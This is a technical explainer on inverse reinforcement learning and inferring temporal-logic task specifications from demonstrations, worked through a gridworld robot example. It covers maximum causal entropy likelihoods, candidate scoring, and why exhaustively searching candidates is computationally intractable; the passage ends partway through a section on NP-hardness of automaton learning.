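# Inferring Rewards and Specifications from Behaviour: Why Exhaustive Search Is Intractable and How Inverse Reinforcement Learning Makes It Feasible

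## Background: behaviour, rewards and task specifications

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The learner knows something about the agent's environment and looks for an objective that would explain the behaviour. Usually the objective is a reward, a function that assigns numbers to situations. In a newer branch of the field, it is a task specification, which sorts whole courses of behaviour into those that do the task and those that do not. Both branches are difficult in practice because there are very many candidate objectives, and scoring even one can take a lot of computation.

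### A robot on a grid

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example that illustrates most of the ideas needed here. A robot moves over a grid of coloured tiles, one tile north, south, east or west at a time, and senses the colour of the tile beneath it. It must reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, without touching a red tile, which is lava. Blue tiles are water, and a robot that steps on one must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. Suppose, to have concrete numbers, that the grid is eight tiles by eight and the robot has ten moves.

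The usual mathematical model of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward. On the grid, the states are the 64 tiles and the actions are the four compass moves. The transition rule might be that any move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many formulations add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent must wait for it. The horizon is the number of time steps in an episode, here ten.

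A policy is a rule for choosing actions, for example "go east along the bottom row, and north everywhere else". A policy may also choose actions at random, with stated probabilities.

A trace is any sequence of states and actions whose length equals the horizon. For example, one trace begins (12, north), (20, east), (21, east), where the tiles are numbered row by row from the bottom. A demonstration is a trace that an agent actually produced while pursuing an objective unknown to the learner. The learner had five demonstrations in the 2017 experiment on this grid.

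A reward gives a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, and the agent tries to make the sum along its trace large. For example, a reward might give 10 for a yellow tile, −50 for a red one and 0 for the rest. A specification is the set of traces that count as doing the task. "Reach yellow and never touch red" is the set of all ten-step traces with at least one yellow tile and no red one. A specification can also be treated as a reward on entire traces, equal to 1 if the trace is in the set and 0 if it is not. Because specifications are sets, they combine predictably. The robot's full task is the intersection of the recharging task and the drying rule.

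The candidate class, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call the "concept class", is the set of rewards or specifications from which the learner chooses. In their experiment, the robot started with the task of recharging and avoiding lava, and the five demonstrations were meant to teach it the drying rule. The class held 930 specifications, each combining that task with one further rule. A small grammar built these rules from the four colours and words such as "not", "if", "once" and "since". The rules included the drying rule and one requiring the robot to be wet before it enters lava.

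Last comes the planner, a program that takes an MDP complete with its reward and computes a good policy. A common kind assigns each state a value V(s), the best total reward obtainable from there on, and looks for values that satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and P the transition rule, and the sum is over all possible next states s′. The planner can start from any guess, compute the right-hand side for every tile, use the results as the new guess, and repeat until the values settle. This works whenever γ is below 1. On each tile, the policy then takes the action that attains the maximum.

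### Why the drying rule needs memory

A reward based only on tile colour cannot express the drying rule. A robot obeys the rule if it crosses blue, then brown, then yellow, but breaks it if it crosses brown, then blue, then yellow. It collects the same three rewards on both routes, so the totals are equal whatever reward each colour has.

Discounting would break this tie by making the order matter, but a more general argument holds even with discounting. Suppose the robot is on a plain tile next to a yellow one. It should step onto yellow at once if it is dry, but go to a brown tile first if it is wet. A reward based on the colour or even the position of tiles gives each continuation from that tile the same value whether the robot arrived wet or dry. It therefore ranks the two continuations the same way in both cases, while the rule requires opposite rankings.

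A reward that depends on the past in this way is non-Markovian. The remedy is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits: one for whether the robot is wet, and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet. The second bit is easy to overlook. It has to be there because the failure is permanent, and a robot that recharges wet and dries off afterwards has still broken the rule. With two bits added, the 64 states become at most 256, and the present state is enough to tell whether the rule holds. In the notation of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, the rule is

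H( (yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown) )

where H means "at every step so far", P "at least once so far" and S "since". Read aloud: whenever the robot is on yellow and has at some time been on blue, it has not been on blue since it was last on brown.

Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, describe the general form of this device, the reward machine. A finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) runs alongside the MDP. At each step, it checks which facts hold, such as "on blue", and updates its own state accordingly. A reward that is non-Markovian in the environment state alone becomes Markovian in the pair of environment state and automaton state, so an ordinary planner can handle it.

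On the grid, the device adds few states because somebody has already worked out which two bits to keep. A learner still trying to discover the rule doesn't know which bits to keep, and different candidate rules may need different ones. Storing the whole past is safe, but it makes the number of states grow exponentially with the horizon, an effect known as the curse of history.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

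| | Forward problem | Inverse problem |
|---|---|---|
| Given | States, actions, transition rule, and a reward or specification | States, actions, transition rule, and demonstrations |
| Sought | A policy that does well | The reward or specification that best explains the demonstrations |
| On the grid | From the rules about lava, water and charging, find a route | From five routes, find the rules |

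Planners solve the forward problem using a known transition rule, while reinforcement learning solves it by trial and error when the rule is unknown. In some versions of the inverse problem, the learner likewise has access to the environment but not to an explicit transition rule.

The standard reason for inferring an objective instead of copying the demonstrated actions is that an objective carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi (2018) give this argument, which goes back to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if the moves become less reliable, a policy that passes one tile from the lava may be a bad one, but the reward that penalises lava needs no change.

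The inverse problem as stated in the table is flawed because it allows a reward that explains any behaviour. If the reward is 0 on every tile, every trace totals 0, so every policy is optimal.

The set of all traces is a specification that every demonstration satisfies, just as every behaviour is optimal under the all-zero reward. To avoid this trivial answer, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, looked for a formula that the demonstrations satisfy and random behaviour does not. Inferring rewards also requires an extra principle, because many nontrivial rewards can fit the same behaviour even after the all-zero reward is ruled out. This principle may be a preference for rewards under which the demonstrator beats the alternatives by a wide margin, or a probability model of how demonstrators choose their actions.

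### From control theory to task specifications

The inverse question is older than reinforcement learning. *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (Kalaba and Bellman, 1963) treated a version of it. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman stated the general problem as finding all the performance indices (objectives) for which a given control law (policy) is optimal. He analysed linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs, and showed that a stable control law is optimal for some such cost exactly when its "return difference", a measure of the effect of feedback, is at least one in absolute value at every frequency. A law that fails this test is not optimal for any cost in the class, so even in this early work the result depended on which objectives were allowed as candidates.

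Economists approached the problem separately. In 1987, Rust extended models of single choices to sequences of choices in order to recover people's preferences from their decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the research from that work onward and shows that the economists' models and a leading family of IRL methods lead to the same formula for choice probabilities.

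In machine learning, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) credits Russell's three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) with introducing IRL. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that Russell had already observed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. It also derived three algorithms, two that require the whole policy and one that needs only sampled traces. The methods have since been applied at much larger scale, and the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google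 Maps trips.

Work on inferring yes-or-no specifications from the behaviour of agents in uncertain environments dates from about 2017. Kasenberg and Scheutz responded to complaints that the rewards IRL produces may be hard for people to understand and that rewards cannot represent complicated objectives that unfold in time. They searched for temporal-logic formulas instead, using genetic programming, which mutates and recombines formulas and keeps the better ones. They tested the method in two simple domains.

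Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also argued that learned rewards can be fragile. They applied a standard IRL method to the demonstrations on the grid without water, using a discount factor of 0.69. The resulting reward sent the robot to a charging tile by a route that avoided the lava. When they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward, the best route led through lava. This happened largely because of the discount, which makes a reward five steps further away count for only about 16 percent as much, so a shorter route can be worth the lava penalty. This is one constructed case, and they grant that a different discount factor would have avoided the problem. Still, it qualifies the claim that rewards carry over to new circumstances, because a learned reward can balance danger against distance in a way that was right only for the original map. A specification that excludes every trace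 with a red tile does not make this trade-off.

Specifications also have limits. No set of traces can express "run as fast as possible", because speed is a matter of degree. Changing the task sometimes solves this problem. For example, if a runner risks losing the race at every time step, the specification "win the race" also leads the runner to go as fast as possible.

More recent work also derives specifications from language. In Parac and Ardon's system, a language model writes the reward machine from a plain-English description of the task, and a vision-language model judges from images which facts hold. The system achieved higher success rates than earlier rewards based on vision-language models across grid navigation, robotic manipulation and object collection in 3D. This approach requires someone to describe the task in words, so when the only evidence is behaviour, the specification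 must still be inferred from it.

### Four terms for computational cost

The computation needed to solve the inverse problem grows with the problem's size, and computer scientists have a few terms for how fast it grows.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of the input, up to a constant factor. Rawat and Rust note that one pass of the planner described above takes on the order of |A|·|S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. For the grid, that is 4 × 64², or 16,384. Doubling the number of tiles quadruples the work, which is tolerable.

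Exponential time means that each unit added to the size of the problem multiplies the work. With four possible moves at each step, a program that tries every sequence of ten moves must try 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. Each further move multiplies that number by four, so faster computers help little.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The classic example is satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With 50 variables there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ settings, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the formula. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual instances of NP-hard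 problems are easy.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find how many solutions there are. For example, the formula "a or b or c" is true for 7 of the 8 possible settings of its variables. A #P-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in #P. Counting solutions is never easier than deciding whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does, and it can be hard even when finding a single solution is trivial.

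If moves on the grid never fail, "is there a ten-move route that does the task?" is a decision question, and "how many of the 1,048,576 ten-move sequences do the task?" is a counting question. Dividing the count by 1,048,576 gives the random satisfaction rate, the probability that a robot choosing its moves at random would do the task.

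## How specification inference becomes an inverse reinforcement learning problem

The learner on the grid knows how moves work, has a few demonstrations, and has a list of rules that might be the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turned this situation into a formal problem with three inputs: the dynamics M (states, actions, a starting state and transition probabilities), a collection X of traces that all have the same length, and a candidate class Φ. A solution is the candidate that is most probably the task, given the dynamics and the traces:

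φ* = the φ in Φ that maximises Pr(φ | M, X)

The definition leaves open how to compute this probability. Bayes' rule splits it into two factors:

Pr(φ | M, X) ∝ Pr(X | M, φ) · Pr(φ)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every candidate". Pr(φ) is the prior, the plausibility of the candidate before any demonstration, which someone has to supply. Pr(X | M, φ) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent pursuing φ would have produced these traces. Computing the likelihood requires a theory of how agents with a given task behave. IRL has such theories for agents that pursue rewards, so the reduction is to express the specification as a reward and use one of them.

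### From a set of traces to a model of behaviour

The reduction starts from the 0/1 reward on whole traces, which the agent receives only at the end. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that the average reward and the success rate determine each other, so replacing 0 and 1 with another pair of distinct numbers leads to the same predicted behaviour.

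Next, the learner assumes that the agent is competent but not perfect, and satisfies φ with some probability p. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022), a doctoral thesis that develops this approach, calls p the agent's competency. The learner can estimate p as the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy φ if there are many of them, but it is better to choose p by hand if there are only a few.

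A success rate alone does not determine how an agent behaves. A robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time might always try the same route, or it might try a different one each day. The principle of maximum entropy chooses the most random distribution over traces that has the required success rate. Entropy measures this randomness and equals −Σ Pr(ξ) log Pr(ξ), where ξ is a trace. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the reason for this choice through a game in which an adversary picks the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. The maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss in that game, where log loss is a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probability to what happens.

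Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues approximate the resulting probability of a trace by

Pr(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · exp(λ φ(ξ)) / Z

Here w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the trace, φ(ξ) is the 0/1 reward, λ takes whatever value gives the success rate p, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an ordinary reward, finding λ and Z can be laborious. For a specification, both disappear, because φ(ξ) has only two possible values. Let W be the sum of w over all satisfying traces and W′ the sum over all the others. The satisfying traces must have total probability p, and the others 1 − p:

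exp(λ) · W / Z = p  and  W′ / Z = 1 − p

An agent that picks every action uniformly at random produces the trace ξ with probability r(ξ) = w(ξ) / (W + W′). It satisfies the specification with probability q = W / (W + W′), which is the random satisfaction rate. Substituting these into the formula gives the closed form:

- Pr(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · p/q, if ξ satisfies φ
- Pr(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it does not

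The model rescales the probability each trace has under random action. If a robot acting at random completes the task 5 percent of the time and the demonstrator completes it 80 percent of the time, the model makes each satisfying trace 16 times as probable as under random action, and each failing trace about 0.21 times as probable. The relative probabilities within each group do not change.

If moves never fail, q is the fraction of all traces that satisfy the specification φ. The likelihood of a satisfying trace is then inversely proportional to the number of traces that satisfy φ. Concept-learning researchers call this the size principle. A demonstration that satisfies a demanding specification is strong evidence for it because few traces would satisfy it by chance.

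### Scoring a candidate

Suppose there are m demonstrations, of which N satisfy φ. If they are independent, their log likelihood is

C + N · ln(p/q) + (m − N) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The constant C collects the terms ln r(ξ). It depends on the demonstrations and the dynamics but not on the candidate, so the learner can ignore it. If p is the observed rate N/m, the rest becomes the score:

score(φ) = m · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

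The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q. It is never negative and equals zero only when p = q. The score therefore measures how hard it would be to mistake the demonstrations for random behaviour if we knew only whether each one satisfied φ. The trivial specification that contains every trace has p = q = 1 and scores zero, so it is no longer chosen by default.

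The formula gives a task and its negation the same score, because replacing p and q with 1 − p and 1 − q leaves the divergence unchanged. If 8 of 10 demonstrations avoid lava and a random robot avoids it 5 percent of the time, then "touch lava" scores the same as "avoid lava". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by requiring the demonstrator to be at least as good as random, so any candidate with p < q has probability zero. This rules out "touch lava", which has p = 0.2 and q = 0.95.

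For example, a tight specification might account for 8 of 10 demonstrations and a looser one for 9.

| | Tight specification | Looser specification |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that satisfy it | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Random satisfaction rate q | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Contribution of the successes | 8 ln(0.8/0.05) = 22.2 | 9 ln(0.9/0.4) = 7.3 |
| Contribution of the failures | 2 ln(0.2/0.95) = −3.1 | 1 ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.8 |
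| Score | 19.1 | 5.5 |

The looser specification fits one more demonstration but scores much lower because a robot moving at random would satisfy it 40 percent of the time. The scores are natural logarithms, so if the priors are equal, a difference of about 13.6 corresponds to odds of roughly 770,000 to 1. The tight candidate is allowed a clumsier agent, with p = 0.8 instead of 0.9, but fixing p at 0.9 for both lowers its score only to 18.6.

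The preference for tight specifications can lead to overfitting. On a grid where moves never fail, take ten different ten-move demonstrations and a candidate specification that contains only those ten traces. All ten satisfy it, and q is 10 in 1,048,576, so the score is about 116. No sensible description of the task could score as high. The thesis warns about this overfitting and counters it with a prior that makes a specification exponentially less probable as its description gets longer. The 930 rules in the grid experiment also offered some protection, since a short grammar generates few sets that fit the data so closely by accident. The choice of candidate class and prior therefore affects the answer as well as the running time.

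### Separating the agent's choices from its luck

The closed form rescales the probabilities of whole traces, and a trace records both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. This is a problem when moves can fail. Gleave and Toyer give an example with two paths to a goal, simplified from the thesis of Brian Ziebart, who introduced maximum entropy IRL. The long path always reaches the goal, while the shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a bad state. Let the specification be "reach the goal", and suppose that the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time. A random choice between the two paths succeeds 75 percent of the time, so the closed form multiplies the probability of each successful trace by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and that of each failed trace by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

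| Outcome | Random choice | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path, reaches goal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Shortcut, reaches goal | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shortcut, ends badly | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the maximum entropy column, the shortcut works 75 percent of the time. No agent can achieve this, because the environment fixes the shortcut's chance of success at 50 percent. An agent can raise its success rate to 90 percent only by choosing the long path more often, as in the last column.

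With numerical rewards, the error can reverse a prediction. If the goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100, the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. Gleave and Toyer show that, for a small enough discount factor, the maximum entropy model still predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut.

The remedy is to maximise causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what has happened so far:

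H(A ‖ S) = E[ −Σ log π(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over time steps t, and π is the policy. The thesis compares this to commentary on a race. A live commentator can use only past positions to describe the next one, while somebody who already knows the finishing order could describe the race more briefly. Another defect of ordinary entropy over whole traces is that, in a random environment, it includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. When transitions are deterministic, that part is zero and the two principles agree. The closed form is therefore sound for deterministic environments, and also for agents that fix their whole plan in advance and do not react to what happens.

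Maximising causal entropy at a given success rate is a constrained optimisation problem. The multiplier attached to the constraint, θ, acts as the size of the reward for success. The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations, in which h is the history so far, s its last state and s′ a possible next state:

- V(h) = θ · φ(h), if h is a complete trace
- V(h) = ln Σ exp(Q(h, a)), summed over actions a, otherwise
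- Q(h, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(h, a, s′), summed over next states s′
- π(a | h) = exp(Q(h, a) − V(h))

These equations have the same structure as the planner's equation in the background section, except that a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the ordinary maximum over actions. Values are now assigned to histories rather than states, because earlier events can affect whether the trace satisfies φ. The equations still take an ordinary average over the environment's moves, so the agent cannot change the probabilities of those moves.

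In the shortcut example, the goal has value θ and the bad state 0, so the long path has Q = θ and the shortcut Q = θ/2. With θ = ln 16, or about 2.77, the Q values are ln 16 and ln 4. The agent then chooses between the paths in the ratio 16 to 4, so it takes the long path 80 percent of the time, as in the table. At θ = 0 it would choose at random, and as θ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call θ the rationality coefficient. Because the success rate rises with θ, the learner can find the right value by binary search.

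Maximum causal entropy is still used well beyond grids. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to mean-field games, which model very large populations of interacting agents.

### Inferring a task from a failed attempt

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared the causal model with the older one on a single failed demonstration, in which a robot on a windy grid had 15 steps to complete its task and a 1 in 32 chance of slipping at each move. They fixed the success rate at 0.9. The candidates were the true task, "avoid lava" alone, "reach a charging tile" alone, and the trivial specification that every trace satisfies. The causal model gave the true task more than three times the likelihood of any rival. The older model gave log likelihoods, relative to the trivial specification, of −2.83 for avoiding lava, −3.16 for recharging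 and −3.17 for the true task. It therefore ranked the trivial specification first and the true task last, almost level with recharging.

This follows from the closed form, which multiplies the probability of a trace that fails a candidate by (1 − p)/(1 − q). That factor is smallest when q is smallest, so if a single demonstration fails several candidates, the most demanding one ranks last. In the formula, failed traces also differ only in their probability under random action, so a robot that slips off its route and steers back towards the charger scores no better than one that wanders about. The causal model scores each action given the current situation, so steering back counts as evidence even if the attempt fails.

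A second test used six demonstrations of the full task on an eight-by-eight grid with ten time steps. In one, the robot kept slipping left and could not dry off in time. The learner received no label identifying the failed demonstration. The table gives log likelihoods relative to the trivial specification, under which the robot moves at random.

| Candidate | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
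| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task scores highest by a margin of 12, or about 160,000 to 1, despite the unmarked failure. Two of its three parts, when tested alone, explain the demonstrations worse than random movement does. This may be because a robot that only had to avoid lava would have no reason to walk past it towards a charger. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small world and eight hand-picked candidates, but the model did recover the intended task even though not every demonstration achieved it.

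### What the reduction gains over labelled examples

Most work on learning temporal rules assumes that the traces are already labelled good or bad. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), for example, requires a label on each demonstration stating whether the execution was acceptable. It computes a probability distribution over formulas built from three kinds of requirement: something always holds, something eventually happens, or one thing happens before another.

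Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) still use this approach in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, where they look for the shortest temporal-logic formula that separates positive from negative traces with at most a chosen fraction of errors. To allow for faulty recordings, they group each recorded trace with all traces that differ from it in at most k facts, and require only that the formula classify at least one trace in each group correctly.

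This protects against sensor errors but not against chance events. If the wind blows a robot into the lava, the recording is accurate and the trace is correctly labelled negative, but the label indicates only that the trace was unacceptable, not what the robot was attempting. A demonstration carries more information because the learner has a model of the dynamics and can compare the action taken with the alternatives. The learner can therefore use unlabelled and even failed demonstrations.

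To use the extra information, the learner needs transition probabilities and an assumption about the demonstrator's competence, neither of which it would need with labelled examples. An error in either distorts the likelihood. For example, if the learner wrongly believes that the floor is not slippery, an accidental step into water looks deliberate.

The same idea now extends beyond yes-or-no tasks. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers a reward machine, the automaton with rewards introduced earlier, from an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. The learner observes neither the rewards nor the machine's internal state. It relies mainly on cases where the agent behaves differently in the same place after two different histories. The machine must be in different internal states after those histories, and a satisfiability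 solver uses this constraint to find the machine. Given the agent's policy for long enough histories, the method provably recovers a machine that would produce the same behaviour. That policy is a stronger input than six traces, and the paper leaves open how many demonstrations it would take to estimate it well enough. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also works without being given which high-level facts, such as tile colours, hold in each state. The learner can request extensions of chosen trajectories, and the paper demonstrates the method on grid worlds.

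### What it gains over numerical rewards, and what it gives up

Two specifications inferred for different parts of a task can be combined with a logical "and". The combined reward is the smaller of the two rewards, so the agent gets 1 only if it satisfies both specifications. Numerical rewards have no equally safe rule. They are usually combined in a weighted sum, which depends on their relative scales and on the discount factor. For example, suppose that one subtask gives a reward of 10 for recharging and another gives a penalty of 5 for recharging while wet. The sum for recharging while wet is still 5, so a robot short of time will do it. A penalty of 15 would stop it, but neither subtask determines which penalty is right.

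The lava failure from the background section is a similar problem within a single learned reward, which traded off the lava penalty against the delay in reaching a charger. Under the specification "reach yellow and never touch red", a trace that includes a red tile earns 0, however short it is.

This protection has limits when moves are uncertain. An agent that maximises the probability of success may still walk close to lava if the detour would probably take too long. And once success is impossible, every remaining outcome scores 0 under a 0/1 reward, so a robot that has touched one red tile has no reason to avoid the next.

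The standard reply to the objection about "run as fast as possible" is to recast the task as "win the race". This is one case of a general technique, and the thesis gives several more. If an episode may end at any step with a fixed probability, an agent with a 0/1 reward prefers short routes because a long one is more likely to be cut off. This is mathematically the same as discounting. A battery that drains at random has a similar effect but lets the agent plan with less urgency while the charge is high. A chance of slipping makes the agent keep its distance from obstacles, though it will still enter a narrow corridor if there is no other way.

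The reply works, but indirectly, because it puts the preference for speed in the dynamics instead of the specification. The strength of that preference then depends on a probability the modeller has to choose, and if no such risk exists in reality, the modeller has to invent one. "As fast as possible" then loses some of the independence from the environment that made specifications attractive. The order of priorities stays the same, since a trace that fails the specification still fails however fast it is.

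### What the reduction leaves unsolved

The reduction gives a likelihood for any candidate specification, but it does not generate the candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia name generating them and choosing a prior as the main open questions of their work. The thesis gives three reasons why the search is hard: the number of possible tasks may be infinite, the learner does not know in advance what the task requires the agent to remember, and specifications are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow towards a better one. The results for six demonstrations show that searching in small steps can also be misleading. A search that tried the three requirements one at a time would give "avoid lava" a score of −22 and might discard it, although it is part of the best answer.

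Each candidate also has its own planning problem. The older closed form needs only p and q, but q is a count over all possible traces. The causal model requires solving the soft Bellman equations, which have one value for every history, so the number of values grows exponentially with the horizon. A new candidate changes which complete traces earn θ, so a learner that scores candidates separately has to solve the equations again for each one, from the last time step back to the first.

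## What exhaustive evaluation costs

The most direct way to infer a specification is to list every candidate, solve the soft Bellman equations for each, and keep the one with the highest probability given the demonstrations. The total computation is the number of candidates multiplied by the planning each one requires. Arora and Doshi list disproportionate growth in computation among the main challenges of IRL in general. Whether the number of candidates or the planning for each one dominates depends on the kind of objective.

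### The cost of scoring one candidate

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia arrange all possible histories in a tree. The root is the starting tile, with one branch for each action. Each action then branches into the environment's possible responses. This repeats at every time step, so each leaf is a complete trace. To score a candidate, the learner solves the soft Bellman equations from the leaves back to the root.

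One such pass gives the policy for one value of the rationality coefficient θ, and the binary search for the right value takes one pass per step. The learner then follows each demonstration down the tree and multiplies the probabilities along the path. The running time for one candidate is therefore on the order of

(|A| · |Aₑ|)^τ · log(1/ε) + τ · |X|

where |A| is the number of actions, |Aₑ| the largest number of outcomes an action can have, τ the horizon, ε the tolerance of the binary search and |X| the number of demonstrations.

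In the experiment with six demonstrations, the robot had ten time steps and four actions, each of which either worked or slipped, so the tree has (4 × 2)¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 leaves. Narrowing the range for θ by a factor of a thousand takes ten passes over the leaves. Following the six demonstrations takes only 60 steps, so the amount of data hardly affects the total computation.

The table shows how long a single pass for each of 930 candidates would take on a computer that handles a billion leaves per second. The earlier grid experiment had the same number of candidates.

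| Horizon | Leaves per candidate | Leaves for 930 candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 | 3.0 × 10⁷ | 0.03 seconds |
| 10 | 1.07 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | about a year |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 34,000 years |

Each extra time step multiplies the work by eight, while each extra candidate adds only one tree. Cutting the class from 930 candidates to one would reduce the work about as much as shortening the episode by three steps.

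An ordinary reward on tiles avoids this growth because the planner needs one value per tile and time step, not one per history. At 16,384 operations per pass, ten time steps take about 164,000 operations. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, however, the curse of history made the temporal-logic method of Kasenberg and Scheutz slow even on MDPs with two states and two actions.

### How many candidates there are

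A specification is any set of traces, so a world with N traces has 2^N specifications. A world with two states, two actions and three time steps has four possible state-action pairs at each step, which gives 4³ = 64 traces and 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, specifications. Scoring them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. With ten steps, the slippery grid has up to 1.07 billion possible traces, and the number of specifications for that many traces has more than 320 million digits.

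No learner can search such a class, and few of its members are tasks that anyone would set. Most are arbitrary lists of traces with no description shorter than the list. Practical methods therefore consider only candidates that have a compact description, such as a small automaton or a short formula.

An automaton is a natural choice because it can serve as a monitor that reads a trace and decides whether the specification holds. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a sequence if it ends in an accepting state. Suppose that the input symbols are the grid's four colours and that a plain tile leaves the state unchanged. An automaton with four states, enough to hold two bits, has 16 combinations of state and symbol, each with four possible next states.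 It also has 2⁴ possible sets of accepting states. With the start state fixed, the total is

4¹⁶ × 2⁴ = 68,719,476,736

or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰. This count treats automata as different even if they differ only in the names of their states, but renaming the other three states accounts for at most a factor of six. Many of the remaining automata also accept the same sequences. Even so, the class grows quickly: with five states, the total is about 3.1 × 10¹⁵. Scoring every four-state automaton separately on the ten-step tree would mean visiting 7.4 × 10¹⁹ leaves.

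Formulas are also numerous. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, count formulas built from two letters, the operators "and" and "or", and three temporal operators. A formula's size is the number of letters and operators in it, and for large sizes, increasing the size by one multiplies the number of formulas by about seven. There are 4,273,830 formulas of size ten, though many of them mean the same thing.

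Numerical rewards are continuous, so it is impossible to list and try them all. Even if each of the grid's 64 tiles could have only one of ten reward values, there would be 10⁶⁴ candidates. For rewards on individual tiles, the number of candidates is therefore a much greater obstacle than the 164,000 operations needed to plan for each one.

### Counting the traces that satisfy a specification

The older maximum entropy model needs no planning, but its closed form uses the random satisfaction rate q. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that computing q is #P-complete in general.

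A logical formula with n variables can be turned into a specification for an agent that makes n choices, each "true" or "false". The specification is the set of choice sequences that make the formula true. An agent that chooses at random satisfies it with probability q, which equals the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. A program that computes q exactly for every such specification can therefore count the solutions of every formula.

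The theorem concerns exact values of q, but a learner can estimate q by simulating random behaviour and recording how often it satisfies the specification. This works well unless q is very small. Estimating q to within about 10 percent takes roughly 2,000 simulations if q is 0.05, but 100 million if q is one in a million. The relative error matters because the score contains the logarithm of 1/q. If no simulated trace satisfies the specification, the estimate of q is zero, and the score becomes infinite for any candidate that fits at least one demonstration. Simulation is therefore least reliable for demanding specifications, which the score favours.

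### Finding a small automaton

The best-known hardness results in this area concern learning from labelled examples. The learner receives sequences labelled "accept" or "reject" and looks for the automaton with the fewest states that classifies them all correctly. Gold and Angluin each published a proof in 1978 that this problem is NP-hard.

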